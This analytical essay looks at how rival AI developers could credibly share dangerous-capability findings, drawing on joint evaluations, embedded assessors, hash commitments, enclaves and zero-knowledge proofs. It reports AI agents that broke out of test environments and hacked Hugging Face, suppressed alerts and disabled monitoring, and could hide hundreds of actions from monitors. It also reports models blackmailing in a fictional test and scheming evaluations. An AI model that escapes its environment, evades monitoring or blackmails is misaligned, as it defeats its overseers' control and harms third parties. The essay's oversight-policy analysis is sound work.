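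Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A rule that required a warning only before public release would therefore not have covered this model, which was comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol.

Two accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack by its own models. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. In that account, OpenAI's own investigation led it to ask Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that its own models were responsible. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead states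 that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

How OpenAI learned of the attack affects how far others can rely on a developer's reports. If OpenAI's staff were already investigating, its monitoring worked, though slowly. If Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI, an attack on a victim with weaker security might never have come to light.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI "knew" only on 20 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Measured from the first signs, the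 delay is over two months instead of one day.

OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it already used for its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A developer can therefore be slow to learn of a danger because it monitors its research models less closely than its public products.

OpenAI published this 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after first announcing the incident (OpenAI, 2026). On the same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had requested the analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The analysis gave outsiders an independent account of how the agents worked together during the attack. The early warning signs fell outside those dates, so readers had to rely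 much more on OpenAI's account of them.

OpenAI also revised its account as it learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that by mid-August the company had disclosed limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that Astra was not involved. Dubach does not consider such revisions a failure if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point. A rival that wants early warnings has to accept that some details will turn out to be wrong, and dated corrections would help it judge whether a mistake was honest.

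### Two findings disclosed before general release

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their capability findings differently. Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI issued a public notice about Astra without any test results.

Anthropic's partners could see for themselves what Mythos Preview could do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one partner, Mozilla, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. That was roughly ten times as many as Mozilla had found with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Both results are much harder to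 dismiss than a statement from Anthropic, because neither Mozilla nor the institute stood to gain from slowing Anthropic's competitors.

A rival could check the finding directly only if it was a Glasswing partner. Landolt and colleagues name Mozilla but not the other partners, so their account leaves unclear whether any rival developer had access, or from what date. If one did, Glasswing would be the closest of these six cases to a verifiable disclosure between competitors. A rival outside the programme could still learn from Mozilla's results, but it couldn't see how much of the work Mozilla's own engineers had done.

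OpenAI's notice about Astra reached every rival at the same time. OpenAI confirmed the finding 25 days later. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the start of the release to 27 days after the notice. A competitor with a similar model had almost four weeks before the release to test it for the same ability or tighten its security. However, it had to decide whether to do so based on OpenAI's word, before OpenAI had confirmed the result.

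Four weeks may be enough time to add tests for a nearly finished model, but it is less likely to be enough to redesign a research network, which a developer might need to do if its model could break out during those tests.

### Cases missing from the record

Six cases are too few to estimate how long developers usually take to disclose an incident, and they aren't a random sample. The table includes only incidents that somebody has disclosed. If a developer discovered a breach in June 2026 and waits until 2027 to report it, the table omits both the breach and its long delay. The delays recorded so far therefore make developers look faster than they are.

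Some incidents may have gone undisclosed because the developer never noticed them, and an agent that can disable monitoring can keep its developer from noticing. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

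Private warnings are also missing from the table. A member of the Frontier Model Forum could have told its competitors about any of these cases through the Forum's confidential channel weeks before the public heard. "Told first" therefore means the first publicly known recipient, and a rival's absence from that column is only weak evidence that rivals heard nothing.

OpenAI may have sent private notices of this general kind. The California Attorney General's Office says in a complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas partly with redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which described selected security incidents in general terms. The complaint's opening pages do not identify the recipients, who could be victims, suppliers, governments or competitors.

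The cases show that developers can disclose bad news quickly when they choose to and that a capability finding can become public before release, but not how often a developer made such a finding and said nothing.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests.

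NPR reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly, and more than outside researchers have found. If so, the three OpenAI cases in the table are a small part of what the company knew. But "lost control" could cover events of very different severity, and some may have been minor, such as an agent that briefly reached a website it was meant to avoid. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

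California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in September, though IBTimes UK gives the month as October.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. No court has ruled on the allegations.

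The state built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, which could make other developers more reluctant to publish theirs. In the worked example, a developer would lose more by giving a warning, even a true one. The civil penalties alone would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 80 incidents, counted once against each of the two named defendants, would come to $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it operates, and either could cost far more.

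But the suit accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. If a court punished concealment and treated prompt reports leniently, developers would have more reason to tell the truth. A trial could also reveal internal records of what OpenAI knew and when, which would give rivals a rare chance to check its past statements.

### What developers publish at release, and what they promise

Surveys of company documents cover more developers than the six cases, but they measure public statements, not private warnings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each for whether a company discloses a particular piece of information about its main model. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 41, though the indicators and the set of companies had also changed.

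Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release. Twelve published tests of what their models could do. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help companies sell their products, while risk results could expose them to lawsuits. Results about hacking or biology can do both, so a developer may present the same ability as a selling point or omit it as a liability.

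A rival developer could seldom confirm even the risk results that were published. Only IBM released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a high capability score might have come from test answers in the training data.

Unraveling had not happened by 2025. If it had, the nine companies that did not report risk results at release would have looked dangerous, and the safer ones would have hurried to publish. Three of the nine (Amazon, Google and Meta) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they may have shared results privately. Some of the nine may have run no tests, and readers usually can't tell which.

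The scoring process suggests that asking questions can get companies to disclose more. After seeing their draft scores, companies corrected, clarified or updated an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. A rival that asked specific questions about a developer's tests might also learn more than one that waited for a report.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to score what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks, the published policies on how each company will manage catastrophic risks. On transparency about test results, Anthropic scored highest at 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, Google DeepMind scored 43%, and the lowest score was 0%. OpenAI lost marks because its framework does not commit it to alert anyone outside the company if a model reaches the Critical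 level.

Another criterion, closer to disclosure between rivals, is whether a company commits to sharing information with its peers and with government. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. Anthropic promised in its framework to tell the Frontier Model Forum, which includes its rivals, and other bodies about possible chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities of concern.

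These scores are a poor guide to what companies do. OpenAI had one of the lowest scores for sharing, yet it told the public about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, although its framework did not require this. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Companies can also revise their frameworks, and Anthropic issued a new version of its own while they were finishing their study.

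All 12 companies scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings, as none promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A rival that sees a favourable outside report therefore can't assume that the company suppressed no others.

### Whether early access helps defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* uses game theory to analyze whether giving defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes software safer. An AI lab can release a model to everyone at once, withhold it, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers can get it. Defenders and attackers then race over the same software flaws.

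To protect users, a defender has to find a flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which users have to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each step has a fixed chance κ of succeeding in any one week, which depends on the AI model the attacker or defender has, so the step takes 1/κ weeks on average.

The table below applies this formula to the paper's rates, assuming that both sides have the same model, the attacker finds the flaw without help from a patch, and a finished patch takes a week to ship.

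| Model that both sides have | Attacker's average time to an exploit (weeks) | Defender's average time to a shipped patch (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Better models speed up both sides, but they help the attacker more. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker finishes about three weeks before the defender. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, the defender takes 10 weeks and the attacker 12, so the patch usually ships first. Users then need about nine more weeks to install it everywhere. Landolt and colleagues based that figure on how long software companies take to fix known flaws.

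In the full game, defenders have an expected loss of 13.2 when both sides have Mythos Preview, where 1 is the damage from one week's use of an unpatched exploit. This is little better than the 13.8 when both sides have GPT-4o. The loss falls to 9.5 if attackers stay one model behind. Withholding the new model from everyone does not put attackers behind, because both sides then keep the old one.

A longer head start protects defenders better but costs the lab more in delayed sales. The best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to fix and about 12 weeks if there is one.

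Landolt and colleagues also varied the success rates to see whether early access stayed the best choice. It did in 80% to 95% of the random draws, depending on which pair of successive models they compared, and in 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. These figures do not capture all the uncertainty, because the rates came from five simulated security experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, who could easily share the same mistakes. They also assumed the cost of delay, although for Mythos Preview early access remained best at every cost the paper examined.

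The 24-week window depends on there being only one lab. If a rival releases a similar model after four weeks, attackers can use that one instead, and the head start ends. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. A developer planning such a window would therefore need to know how close its rivals were, and might have to persuade them to wait too.

*The Oracle's Gambit* shows when a developer should give defenders a head start, but does not address whether anyone would believe the developer's reasons. Its game assumes that the developer knows exactly how capable its model is, and that defenders and attackers act as if they know too. In practice, a defender has to decide whether to assign its engineers before it has seen any results, and a rival without access to the model has to decide whether the danger is real or the developer is only trying to slow the rival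 down.

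## Joint evaluation and outside assessors

A developer that can test a rival's model can check its capabilities directly instead of guessing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other this access in June and early July 2025, and each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI (2025) tested the same two Claude models.

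All six models were already on the market. Both companies used the public API, the interface for outside programmers, and each relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the other's tests. Anthropic had no access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning, so it left out tests that depended on it. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted from it.

The exercise did not include GPT-5, the model for which a rival's check would have been most useful, because it was not yet available to Anthropic. OpenAI launched it in early August, about a month after the testing ended.

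### What the two companies found

Most of the tests measured how models tend to behave, such as whether they flatter users or help with crimes. They did not measure whether a model could build a weapon or break into a hardened system. Some of the results were:

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests in extreme scenarios | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
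| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional scenario, modified for these models | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for both Claude models and o3 |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web search | Claude models refused up to 70% |

Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

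OpenAI tested models for scheming by running them 100 times in each of 13 simulated situations to see whether they would misbehave and then lie about it. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed almost equally overall. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. However, when OpenAI's staff read the answers to one of the jailbreak tests, they concluded that most of the apparent gap came from errors by the automatic grader.

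Several of these results are easy to believe because they favoured a competitor. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, and OpenAI had none to rank the Claude models first at following an operator's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. Other researchers could also run similar tests on the same models, though without the relaxed filters.

Neither company claimed its comparisons were exact. Anthropic used software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. The Claude models were much more successful at hidden sabotage, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own setup, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between steps. OpenAI had designed almost all its scheming scenarios around its own smaller models.

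Weak elicitation can therefore be a problem for a rival as well as for the model's developer.

OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run. Anthropic considered the coordination resource-intensive and expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing. It preferred to publish its test materials for others to use. Published materials would help two developers compare results, but developer B still could not run the tests on developer A's unreleased model.

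The company that grants access can also withdraw it. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, which reposts a trade-press article, reports that Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use.

### The agreement that The Information reported

On 21 September 2026, The Information reported on OpenAI and Anthropic's plan for a legally binding testing agreement, and other outlets soon disagreed about its status. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint described the talks as ongoing. Two days after Rai's article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had fallen through.

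The original article fully supports neither version. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* has a past-tense headline, and its opening places the idea in "the recent past", before OpenAI's security incidents. A fuller Korean account, SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, adds that lawyers had worked on finalising the agreement earlier in the year. The Information's source did not know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before the incidents, and both companies declined to comment.

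The negotiations therefore appear to have taken place in the first half of 2026 and were probably not under way in September. It is unknown whether they ended in a signed contract. Ehsan's claim that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons" is weakly supported because it comes from a summary on The AI Daily Brief, a podcast.

Even a signed agreement would have covered only commercially available models. It would have excluded both the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and the next version of Astra. ITPro reports that OpenAI decided not to release that version after it failed to stay within the scope of its tasks.

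B could still have used the agreement to check A's earlier statements. If A warned B in August and put the model on sale in September, B could test it then. That would be too late to help B decide whether to wait, but A would know in August that a test was coming. The test might miss the ability if A added safeguards that hid it before the sale. The companies also planned to promise not to keep each other's data, which could make it harder for B to prove what it had found.

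SBS reports that on 15 September Elon Musk suggested that rival developers review each other's models before release. According to Ehsan, Musk also said that a developer that released a model despite a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability.

Liability would make B's warnings harder for A to ignore, but it also gives A a reason to keep B out. Ehsan argues that the first company to accept such testing creates a written record of known risks that a company staying out avoids. He adds that a tester could use a model's answers to train a cheaper copy. Antitrust suits are another deterrent. SBS reports that paying subscribers filed a class action on 20 September, eight days after Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to coordinate the pace of development.

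### Assessors inside the company

A developer can show an outside assessor more than it would show a rival, because the assessor does not sell a competing model. Assessors have examined some models before release, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic did not examine each other's models before release in 2025.

Most outside tests have still used an external interface. For example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve what it published.

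*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators closer access to developers. The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices and could use its systems, read its documents and talk to its staff, much as an employee could. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that:

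- assessors get the same access as employees who do similar work, and an explanation whenever the developer refuses a request;
- assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter;
- the developer can redact sensitive information, but the assessor keeps editorial control and states whether the redactions affect its conclusions;
- serious or unresolved concerns go to the developer's board or another oversight body, and eventually to government if nobody acts on them.

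In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified this. (They investigated the Hugging Face break-in separately.)

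An API test would probably not have revealed these flaws, because they were in the systems around the model. The pilots therefore show that assessors with access to a company's internal systems can find problems its own staff missed. They are weaker evidence that assessors could confirm a dangerous-capability finding, because they examined monitoring rather than the full extent of what a model could do.

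### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four assessors. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

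| Assessor | What it will examine | Planned length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
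| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Unclear | Some lessons, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

All four assessments concern alignment, monitoring or safeguards. They could provide evidence about whether a model acts outside its instructions, which is one kind of dangerous-capability finding. But none is meant to measure a model's ability to hack or help build weapons, so none would directly check a warning like the one OpenAI gave about Astra in August.

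### Whether an assessor may warn a rival

None of the reported terms lets an assessor share a finding privately with another developer, and METR's non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that such sharing is restricted. After the monitoring exercise, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redacted material.

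Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but before publishing something it learned from an OpenAI employee, it must establish the fact independently or get OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones a rival is least able to test. The reported terms for METR and Goodfire include nothing about warning rivals. Charnock and colleagues do not list rivals among their options for escalating a concern.

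A rival must therefore wait for a public report. In the monitoring exercise, METR and Redwood announced their findings 72 days after the work ended, and B could easily have launched a model in that time.

The secrecy addresses a fear among AI companies, reported by The Straits Times, that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. But the same assessor may work with competing developers, and METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. An assessor could know that developer A's model has a severe ability, then visit developer B just before B launches a similar model, and have no right to tell B.

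A could solve much of this by authorising its assessor to tell named rivals only whether a model had met an agreed threshold, as the third party does in the escrow arrangement. However, even that message could make B hurry.

### How an expected test changes the earlier statement

An assessor can make A more honest even without speaking to B, as long as A expects somebody to test its claim and expects to lose something if the claim is false. A's statement is then no longer cheap talk, because lying would leave A worse off than telling the truth.

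In the worked example, B responds to a warning by waiting for joint evaluation, so a false alarm already leads to a test. When g is 3, A still gains 2 from lying, because A loses nothing when the test exposes the lie.

Now suppose that A loses F if a test fails to confirm its warning. Let s be the chance that the test takes place as promised, and d the chance that it reveals a severe ability if the model has one. If the finding is mild, the test will not confirm the warning, so A expects to lose sF by lying. A is honest if sF is at least 2. If the test is certain to take place, a penalty of 2 is enough, but if the chance is only one half, the penalty must be at least 4.

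An honest A may also face the penalty, because a weak test can miss a real ability. A's expected loss from a true warning is s(1 − d)F. A will still give the warning if this loss is at most 7, which is what A gains by stopping B from launching in the severe case. If s and d are both 0.5, the penalty F can be anywhere from 4 to 28. With a penalty of 4, A's expected loss is 1 for a true warning and 2 for a false one.

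An embedded assessor is better placed than a rival to tell whether A reported its results honestly. If B can't reproduce A's result, B may not know whether A lied or B's own test was poor. An assessor who can read A's original test records can compare them with what A told B. A would then be punished only for misreporting its results, so it could safely give an honest warning even if nobody could repeat the test.

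A faster evaluation could replace the penalty. Suppose a 12-week delay gives A a lead worth 3, and the lead's value is proportional to the delay. If the evaluation takes four weeks, the lead is worth 1, and A no longer gains from a false alarm.

### What the test has to include

The test has to use the model version that A described. Developers keep training models and adding safeguards, so a later version may be more or less dangerous. A could keep a copy of the original for the assessor, and automated certificates may eventually be able to prove that the copy is the same version.

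The assessor also needs enough access and time. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI systems, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and later attacked the released version. It found two vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers could not use them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI then combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. If it had stopped testing before trying this combination, it would have reported much less danger.

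A's claim must also be specific enough for the assessor to check against A's records. Nobody could easily penalise A for saying only that it could not rule out a severe ability.

Credible disclosure also requires a penalty for misleading a rival, and none of the reported agreements sets one. An unfavorable public report could still damage a developer's reputation or lead to a lawsuit, but only if the assessor is free to publish.

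Joint evaluation can't catch understatement, because if A falsely reports a mild finding, B launches and no joint evaluation follows. Assessors would therefore have to test models regardless of what A said. Suppose hiding a severe finding is worth 2 to A, assessors test half of all models, and each test has a 50% chance of revealing the ability. Assessors would catch a quarter of the lies, so the penalty would have to be at least 8 to deter A.

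### Assessors who depend on their hosts

Critics object that the developer decides what its assessor can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose which employees they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what they have missed.

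Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired also criticised the arrangement. According to thezvi, they argued that it makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing assessors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access.

An assessor may also hope for more work from the company it assesses. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

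Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI may still withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether those reasons are genuine.

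The pilots are somewhat reassuring because METR and Redwood reported serious flaws even though OpenAI controlled their access. But readers see only the published findings.

Laws can stop a developer from refusing all scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety law. But because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor still has an interest in pleasing its client.

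B can learn from an assessor that is only partly independent. Suppose A always claims a severe finding, B initially puts the probability that the claim is true at 0.3, and the assessor confirms 90% of true claims. A confirmation is then enough to make B wait if the assessor confirms no more than about 58% of false claims.

The standard for reassurance is stricter when B already suspects danger. Suppose B puts the chance of a severe ability at 0.6, and the assessor clears 90% of mild models. B can safely launch after a clearance only if the assessor clears fewer than 40% of severe models. An assessor could wrongly clear a severe model because of deference to A, restricted access or weak elicitation. To judge how often this happens, B needs to know what the assessor asked to see and what A refused to show.

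## Proving a test result without handing over the model

When an assessor vouches for developer A's finding, developer B has to trust the assessor's competence and independence. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of that trust with evidence that B can check without seeing A's model. Such evidence can show that a particular computation gave a particular result, but not that A chose the right test or disclosed every result to B.

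### Fixing a report in advance

A hash function is a standard procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, so the string can be used to identify the file.

On the day developer A makes a finding, it writes a report, adds a long random number to it, and sends developer B the fingerprint of the combined text. Later, A sends B the report and the random number, and B checks that they produce the same fingerprint. Without the random number, B could identify a short report before A discloses it by computing the fingerprints of likely reports, such as "severe" and "mild", and comparing them with the one A sent.

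*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) compares this general kind of commitment to a sealed envelope. The receiver can't read the message until the sender opens the envelope, and the sender can't change the message after sealing it.

A hash commitment proves that a test report existed when developer A sent the hash and that A has not altered it since. The report may still be false. A could also commit to two reports, one with the result "severe" and the other "mild", and later reveal whichever suited it. Developer B can prevent this by accepting only commitments in a public log that allows one entry for each test of each model.

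A can also refuse to open its report. In Halpern and colleagues' example game, a player who destroys her envelope automatically loses. B could similarly assume that an unopened report contains whatever A would least like B to believe.

Commitments take almost no computation and work for a model of any size. They are mainly useful for making lies easier to catch later, and reputation depends on lies being caught. For example, OpenAI confirmed its August warning about Astra 25 days after giving it. If it had also sent its rivals a fingerprint of its early test results in August, they could have used it in September to check OpenAI's account of those results.

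*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar procedure, run on a blockchain, for the test scores that AI companies report. In its pilot study, AI judges changed some of their scores after the reveal, which is a reason to keep graders from knowing whose model they are grading.

### Running the test inside secure hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to certify the test itself. They use an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. The chip can use a built-in secret key to sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software inside the enclave.

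The test has five steps:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts up from publicly known software, creates an encryption key, and publishes an attestation that the key is its own.
3. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts its model with the key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, and outputs a single overall result.
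5. The enclave publishes an attestation that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions.

The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training). B can check the final attestation without asking either of them.

An attestation makes human help much harder to hide. The answers must come from the model and code whose fingerprints are in the attestation, so an expert could not have typed them in during the test. The attestation also helps B check which version A later releases. If A runs the released model in an enclave, the enclave can refuse to load any model with a different fingerprint and can attach a new attestation to every answer.

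The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, in an enclave on an Amazon service. The service's enclaves used ordinary processors instead of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. The table compares the prototype with the same model on a GPU outside an enclave. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Measure | In the enclave | On a GPU, without an enclave |
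|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

On these figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that ratio matches a run on ordinary processors without an enclave. A test in which the model writes a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with suitable GPUs could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

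The score was lower in the enclave partly because Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into memory. A developer that wants its model to look harmless could benefit from the lower score without lying. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable.

B also has to trust the hardware's maker, because anyone who breaks the enclave could forge an attestation or steal the model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. However, this gives a thief more chances to steal the model, since breaking any one of the enclaves would expose it. The maker may also be a competitor, since some makers, such as Amazon, develop their own AI models.

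Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that enclaves were still far from able to hold the largest models. A model too large for one GPU needs several working together, which secure GPUs could not yet do. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that attestation ties a test to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

The prototype was also best suited to small sets of questions. A hacking test needs a practice network to attack, but an attestation covers only what happens inside the enclave. If the network ran outside the enclave, A could make it easier or harder to break into without changing any of the certified fingerprints.

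### Proving a score with mathematics alone

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be, "The model with this fingerprint got this score on this test." B has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not A or a hardware maker.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system for this. The software first rewrites the model as a long list of equations that all hold only if the computer does every calculation correctly. The developer runs the test as usual and records the answers. For each question, the developer then produces a proof that a model with the published fingerprint gives the recorded answer. A final proof can combine these and count the correct answers, so outsiders see only the score.

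Producing a proof takes far more work than running the model. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had only 250,000 weights, and a single proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. They concluded that their system was not yet usable for the most advanced models.

Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) timed the main operations needed to prove a score. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a system that proves whole replies, and also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic built.

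| System | Weights in the model | What was timed | Time | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | One proof | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
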